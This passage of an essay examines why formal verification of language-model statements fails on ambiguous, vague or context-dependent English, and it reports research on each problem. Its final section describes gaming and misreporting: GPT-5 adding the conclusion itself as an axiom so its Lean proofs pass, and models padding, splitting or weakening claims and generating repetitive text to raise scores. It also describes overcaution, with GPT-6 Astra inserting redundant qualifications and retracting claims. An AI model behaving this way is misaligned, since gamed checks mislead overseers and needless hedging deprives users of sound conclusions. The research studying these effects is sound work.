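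For the analyses with only informal sketches, the system can still generate Lean proofs for particular cases, and the kernel and the axiom audit check each one. Each proof establishes its own formal statement, but whether that statement is a sound legal conclusion depends on the method that produced it, which Lean hasn't verified.

Koomullil compares the system to a verified calculator, which guarantees the arithmetic but leaves the user responsible for the figures. The only case study so far uses an invented patent claim for a memory module, with no real product documents and no court decision to compare against. Testing the scores on decided cases would show how often the input figures are right.

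## Why ordinary language resists formal checking

ARc's solver and Lean's kernel each check a formula, but the reader relies on a sentence that may not mean the same thing. As the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) puts it, "Formal verification is only as sound as its specification."

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested an agent that translated statements from ordinary language into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed, but only 57.7% also passed a check of their meaning. Human reviewers attributed most of the difference, 23.8 of 29.5 percentage points, to translation errors.

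Better models will remove many of these errors, but others will remain because a sentence may have no single correct formal translation, as *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out.

### Two formulas for one sentence

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, give the example "Every student read a book", which has two correct translations:

- Separate books: ∀*y* (Student(*y*) → ∃*x* (Book(*x*) ∧ Read(*y*, *x*)))
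- One shared book: ∃*x* (Book(*x*) ∧ ∀*y* (Student(*y*) → Read(*y*, *x*)))

"Every student read a book" can be translated into two logical formulas using the symbols ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). The students may have read different books if ∀ governs ∃, but must all have read the same one if ∃ governs ∀. Linguists call this an ambiguity of scope. If three students each read a different book, a checker using the first formula accepts the sentence and a checker using the second rejects it. Similarly, "every patient on the ward reacted to an antibiotic" could describe several unrelated allergies or one contaminated batch. Clark and Katz cite an audit of translation datasets in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading.

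Words about time cause similar trouble. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, describe a system that translates requirements into temporal logic, which adds operators for "eventually" (F), "always from now on" (G) and "until" (U). One benchmark instruction tells a robot to go first to *A*, then to *B*, and stay there. It can mean either of these:

- Loose: F(*A* ∧ F G *B*)
- Strict: (¬*B* U *A*) ∧ F(*A* ∧ F G *B*)

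A robot that passes through *B* on its way to *A* satisfies the loose formula but breaks the strict one. The benchmark labels this one-line instruction with the loose formula. Saha and colleagues, who audited the benchmark, prefer the strict one because they think the writer must have had a reason to include the word "first".

Saha and colleagues audited four benchmarks and removed 154 entries, or 48.43% of the total. Only 60 of these, about 19% of all entries, were ambiguous about timing. Of the rest, 76 were duplicates that appeared in both the training and the test data, and 18 had formulas that were wrong, trivial or unsuited to the team's version of the logic. The team also rewrote seven sentences in which a word such as "there" could refer to two places.

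Removing those 60 ambiguous entries raised the share of NeuroSTAR's formulas that matched the labels from 75.8% to 100% on one synthetic benchmark. The earlier mismatches came from disagreement about what the sentences meant, not from a weakness in the translator.

### Vague words

Suppose the hospital's assistant writes, "The patient recently had a reaction to penicillin." A formula that checks this sentence needs a cut-off, such as `monthsSinceReaction <= 12` or `monthsSinceReaction <= 60`. If the reaction was three years ago, the sentence is false under the 12-month rule and true under the 60-month rule. Neither cut-off captures what "recently" means, because a reaction doesn't stop being recent from one day to the next.

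A checker could accept the sentence only if it is true under every reasonable cut-off. If the reasonable range runs from 12 to 60 months, a reaction six months ago is recent, one ten years ago is not, and one three years ago gets no verdict. Philosophers call this approach supervaluationism. It resembles Bronder's method of trying every value of a missing cell, and it would also work for scope if the checker accepted only conclusions that follow under both readings. The approach lowers coverage, and someone still has to choose the limits of 12 and 60 months, which are about as arbitrary as a single cut-off.

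When translators turn ordinary language into formulas, they often drop vague phrases. Virginia's driving code requires drivers to pull over for an emergency vehicle "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit". NeuroSTAR translated this phrase as "eventually", so a driver who pulls over an hour later satisfies the resulting formula. Saha and colleagues nevertheless present this translation as an example of the system's strengths.

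### Concepts with no symbol

A translator can use only the symbols it has, which is how a fake doctor's note could get past ARc.

Saha and colleagues met this problem on a larger scale when they applied NeuroSTAR to 108 sections of the Virginia code. A language model first read the code and wrote a list of 352 basic propositions, such as whether a vehicle has stopped. Missing vocabulary was still the main obstacle. The section on aggressive driving describes several kinds, including speeding, following too closely and ignoring lane markings. The translation reduced all of them to one proposition:

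G ¬`ego_aggressive_driving`

This means that the car never drives aggressively, which is faithful to the law but nearly useless to software that works only with speeds and distances, because someone still has to decide when driving counts as aggressive. Distances in feet, speeds and the names of particular roads often disappeared for the same reason.

The laws were also much harder to translate consistently than the benchmark sentences. They averaged 273 words, compared with 9 for a set of robot instructions. Four translators produced formulas with the same meaning for 86.7% of the robot instructions and 25.0% of the laws.

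There were no correct formulas to compare the translations with, so Saha and colleagues used an indirect test. For each formula, software generated one sequence of events that broke it, and human reviewers judged whether that sequence also broke the law. They said it did for 89 of the 106 formulas reviewed, or 83.9%. The test can reveal a formula that forbids too much but can easily miss one that forbids too little. The formula about emergency vehicles, for example, would pass if the sequence showed a driver who never pulled over.

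The list of symbols has to exist before the translation starts. A developer can add symbols for any particular law, but ordinary speakers can introduce a new concept in any sentence.

### Meaning that depends on context

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on logic problems in English. One premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The models had to determine whether it follows that the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. They translated the premise differently:

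- GPT-5: `WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo`
- DeepSeek-R1: `wonMostMedals US lastOlympic`

GPT-5's formula keeps the wording, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it without a further rule connecting the place to the event. DeepSeek-R1's formula is identical to the conclusion, so the proof is trivial.

A reader in 2022 would have supplied the connection without noticing, but it depends on the date. Tokyo also hosted the Olympics in 1964, when the Soviet Union won more medals than the United States, and Tokyo stopped being the most recent host in 2024. The sentence contains none of this information, so a translator given only the sentence can't recover it.

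### True statements that mislead

In the cases above, a better formula would at least help. That isn't so when a statement misleads by what it leaves out. Suppose the assistant writes, "The patient took penicillin in 2019 and 2021 without a reaction." The formula is straightforward:

`tolerated(2019) ∧ tolerated(2021)`

The record confirms both parts, but it also shows that she collapsed after a dose in 2023. A doctor who reads the sentence will conclude that penicillin is safe for her, because a colleague who knew about the collapse would have mentioned it. The philosopher Paul Grice called this expectation the maxim of quantity: cooperative speakers give as much information as the purpose requires. Every faithful translation of the sentence is true, so none will expose the omission.

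A schema can turn some omissions into false claims. If the assistant must list every dose of penicillin in the record, leaving out a dose from 2023 makes the list wrong, and a search of the record can detect the error. This works only for omissions that someone has anticipated.

### Checking the translation

Another model can compare the formula with the sentence, but it must also interpret the sentence, so it can be wrong for the same reasons. When Kim and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge, it missed DeepSeek-R1's change to the medal premise. It also missed a case in which "a design by Max" became a design that Max adores.

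The model judging a translation can also be less reliable than the model that wrote it. In *Beyond Compilation*, the model judge agreed with human reviewers 91.5% of the time. But when GPT-5.2 graded translations by two newer models, it rejected 54, and a later review found translation errors in only 4 of them.

When a model translated and proved in one pass, Kim and colleagues found no evidence that it systematically distorted the translation to get a proof. They then separated the steps, having the model write the formulas first and telling it not to change them while proving. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, and in more than half of the cases they analysed, the added axiom was the conclusion itself. Software can catch this by comparing the formulas before and after the proof. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the formulas, but its mistakes were already in the first version, so this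 comparison cannot catch them.

Another method is to translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original. This can hide an ambiguity. Both formulas for "Every student read a book" could reasonably be translated back into the same sentence, so the comparison would succeed whichever reading the translator had chosen. Clark and Katz used small models to test a version that translates the formula into English and then back into a formula. On one benchmark, it rejected only 22.0% of formulas with a planted error.

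Several translations help when their errors are independent. Suppose some shared flaw, such as a misleading variable description, causes every translator to fail on a share *s* of sentences. On the rest, each of *n* translators errs independently with probability *e*. The probability that all of them are wrong is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*eⁿ*

If *s* is 5% and *e* is 15%, a single translator is wrong 19% of the time, and three are all wrong 5.3% of the time. Adding more translators cannot bring the second figure below 5%.

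NeuroSTAR makes good use of disagreement among its four translators. When their formulas differ, software finds sequences of events that some formulas allow and others forbid. A model then judges whether each sequence fits the original sentence, which is easier than judging whether a whole formula is right. On unambiguous robot instructions, accuracy was 96.4%, compared with an average of 93.4% for the same models alone. But the four translators are two models, each run at two levels of randomness. They share one list of propositions, and one of the two models is also the judge. If all four translators agree at the outset, the system accepts their formula without a further check.

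Clark and Katz make the check more independent by using an English grammar that linguists wrote by hand. The grammar lists the readings a sentence permits, and the solver Z3 tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. If the software can't analyse the sentence completely and finds no match, it abstains. It made no mistakes on 2,000 sentence-formula pairs, half of which had a planted error. The best model judge accepted about half of the faulty formulas, but the judges were small, and stronger ones would probably do better.

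This independence reduces the number of questions the system can answer. When every sentence in a problem had to pass, all the system's answers were right, but it answered only 25.5% to 70.2% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. These benchmarks use much simpler English than a clinic letter does.

A formula can also match a permitted reading of a sentence without matching the intended one. The system accepted some formulas that treated "Some *A* is not *P*" as "No *A* is *P*". The grammar allows that reading, but speakers rarely intend it. A hospital that asked whether some nurse is not trained could receive a certified formula meaning that no nurse is trained.

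### What controlled languages give up

A writer can avoid some of these problems by using a controlled language, a restricted form of English with fixed rules of interpretation. Attempto Controlled English, which began at the University of Zurich in the 1990s, is a well-known example. Software translates each permitted sentence into one formula. Scope follows word order, so "Every student reads a book" allows each student to read a different book. A writer who means one shared book has to write, "There is a book that every student reads." In "Every student sees a teacher with a telescope", the students have the telescopes. If the teachers have them, the writer has to use "a teacher who has a telescope" instead.

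These rules settle grammar, but they leave the meaning of most nouns, verbs and adjectives open. In Attempto, "recent" is still vague, undefined concepts stay undefined, and omissions can still mislead. The language also has no past tense, which is awkward for medical records. Readers who haven't learned the rules may not notice that a sentence has only one official meaning, and may interpret it differently.

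*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) considers requiring models to write their reasoning in controlled English, as a compromise between prose and logic. A more modest use of controlled English is to show people what a formal translation means. In *ABDA-NL* (2026), Bowers, Caminada and colleagues describe a tool in which a model turns a user's request into a formal rule and software displays that rule as an IF … THEN sentence. The user must approve the rule before it takes effect. A second model can comment on the translation but can't block it.

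The displayed sentences distinguish rules that hold "necessarily" from rules that hold "normally". In one example, from a court case about a baseball, if Popov testified that he had full control of the ball, then normally he did. Another rule can cancel that conclusion if his testimony is inconsistent. ARc's logic has no such exceptions, which is why the two Ryanair rules contradicted each other. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that two runs may formalize the same request differently. They rely on the user to choose but report no test of how often users notice a bad translation.

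### The case for solvers and the case for judges

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that certified correctness requires a symbolic checker, a program that applies explicit rules. Their main point is that accuracy is an average over many answers, so it can't certify any single one. Users of a model that is right 99.9% of the time still don't know which answers are wrong.

Sudoku is their main example. One neural network solved 98.3% of puzzles like those it had trained on, but only 3.2% of a harder set with fewer starting digits. The best purely neural solver they discuss still failed on about 10.5% of the harder puzzles after thousands of attempts at each. A program can check a finished grid in less than a microsecond. If it sends every failed grid to a conventional solver, all the answers that reach the user are correct.

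The argument is convincing under the conditions that Kong and colleagues set: the rules are explicit, checking is much easier than solving, and mistakes have serious consequences. But a Sudoku grid is already in formal notation, so it avoids every difficulty described above. Kong and colleagues answer the objection that real rules are messier by saying that a system can certify compliance with the explicit rules and leave the rest to a model, which is better than certifying nothing. That is reasonable if the reader can see which part was certified.

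The best argument for learned judges is that they can give a verdict on any sentence. A judge can consider whether three years ago counts as recent, work out which Olympics a writer meant, and notice that an answer left out the dose in 2023. Developers can also measure a judge's errors by comparing its verdicts with those of human reviewers. Kong and colleagues, whose standard is less than 1% violations, object that such judges accept too many wrong answers to meet it. The judges in the fact-checking tests fell far short of that standard.

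The same objection applies when a language model translates sentences for a solver. Kong and colleagues would count such a system as certified if the solver is sound, although they list mistranslation among the known failures of current systems.

A system therefore needs learned judgment to check ordinary sentences, whether or not it first translates them into formulas. Translation makes that judgment visible as a formula and the subsequent reasoning exact. This is worth the extra work when an answer depends on many interacting rules, as admission to the park did. When the question is only whether one note supports one claim, translation mostly adds another step where errors can occur.

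### Training a model to pass the check

Developers often use a checker's verdicts to train the model. If reinforcement learning rewards outputs for passing the check, the model becomes more likely to produce whatever passes, including outputs that exploit gaps in the check.

Feedback can have a similar effect without training, as it did in the VeriCoT tests. In *Beyond Compilation*, Lean's error messages helped the agent produce many more well-formed translations, but nearly half of that gain came from translations with the wrong meaning. Clark and Katz gave models up to three chances to repair 500 rejected formulas. A short diagnosis led to an accepted formula in 22.8% of cases. Showing the model the formulas that would pass raised this to 62.6%, but a model can then copy one without working out which reading the writer intended.

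A model can also pass a check more often by making weaker claims. Suppose "The patient is allergic to penicillin" passes 80% of the time and "The patient may have reacted to a medicine" passes 99% of the time. If every accepted claim earns one point, the weaker claim earns more on average. The stronger claim must earn at least 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, times as many points to be worth making. Someone therefore has to score how informative each claim is, which is another judgment about ordinary language.

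Splitting claims can also raise an answer's score without removing its errors. An answer with two supported and two unsupported claims scores 50%. If the model divides each supported claim into three smaller ones, six of its eight claims pass and the score rises to 75%. Evidence can also pass a check without supporting the claim, as when Lean accepted GPT-5 proofs that assumed their own conclusion.

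Experiments have found several of these effects. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that a model trained only to get its facts right beat the original model in 43.5% of comparisons, partly because some of its facts were less relevant to the question. Adding a reward for detail produced the highest factual precision of any version, 74.5%, but the lowest win rate, 36.9%. With a reward for relevance, the model won 54.4% of comparisons, and its precision was still 23.1 points above the original's.

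A better checker helps only with the criteria it is given. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained against lists of criteria. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with a weak checker and 0.95 with a strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even the science model trained with the strong checker won only 37.6% of comparisons with its original version. The strong checker applied the criteria more accurately, but the lists left out important kinds of failure, much as the Virginia vocabulary left out kinds of driving.

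Adding another reward can create another way to score well without improving the response. One experiment in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) gave a bonus to responses that passed the check and that a reference model considered likely. The trained model produced long, repetitive text, because repetition is easy to predict. Average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

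*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models retreat to weaker claims. In the study, twelve models revised 77 paragraphs from pre-ChatGPT computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs that analysed results, GPT-6 Astra added 1.30 qualifications per 100 words that had no basis in the text it received, compared with 0.04 in the originals. It also retracted 7.9% of the original claims, while no other model retracted more than 1%. When asked only to polish the text, none of the models added such qualifications.

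Two PhD students compared a sample of the changes with the full papers and found some of this caution justified. Of the 18 changes to GPT-6 Astra's paragraphs that both called retractions, they agreed that 13 were warranted and one was unnecessary. The added qualifications were less useful. Of 60 from three models, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. A checker cannot easily reject a redundant qualification, because a sentence such as "these results do not establish a general rule" is usually true.

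Liao and colleagues observed only how the models behaved, so they can't say whether training caused the defensive writing. Training could cause it if a developer used scores from AI reviewers like the ones they tested as a reward. When another model deleted only the qualifications, these reviewers' overall scores fell by 0.82 on a ten-point scale and their scores for soundness fell by 1.12, though some of the drop may reflect lost content. Four human readers found GPT-6 Astra's defensive revisions harder to read than its polished ones.
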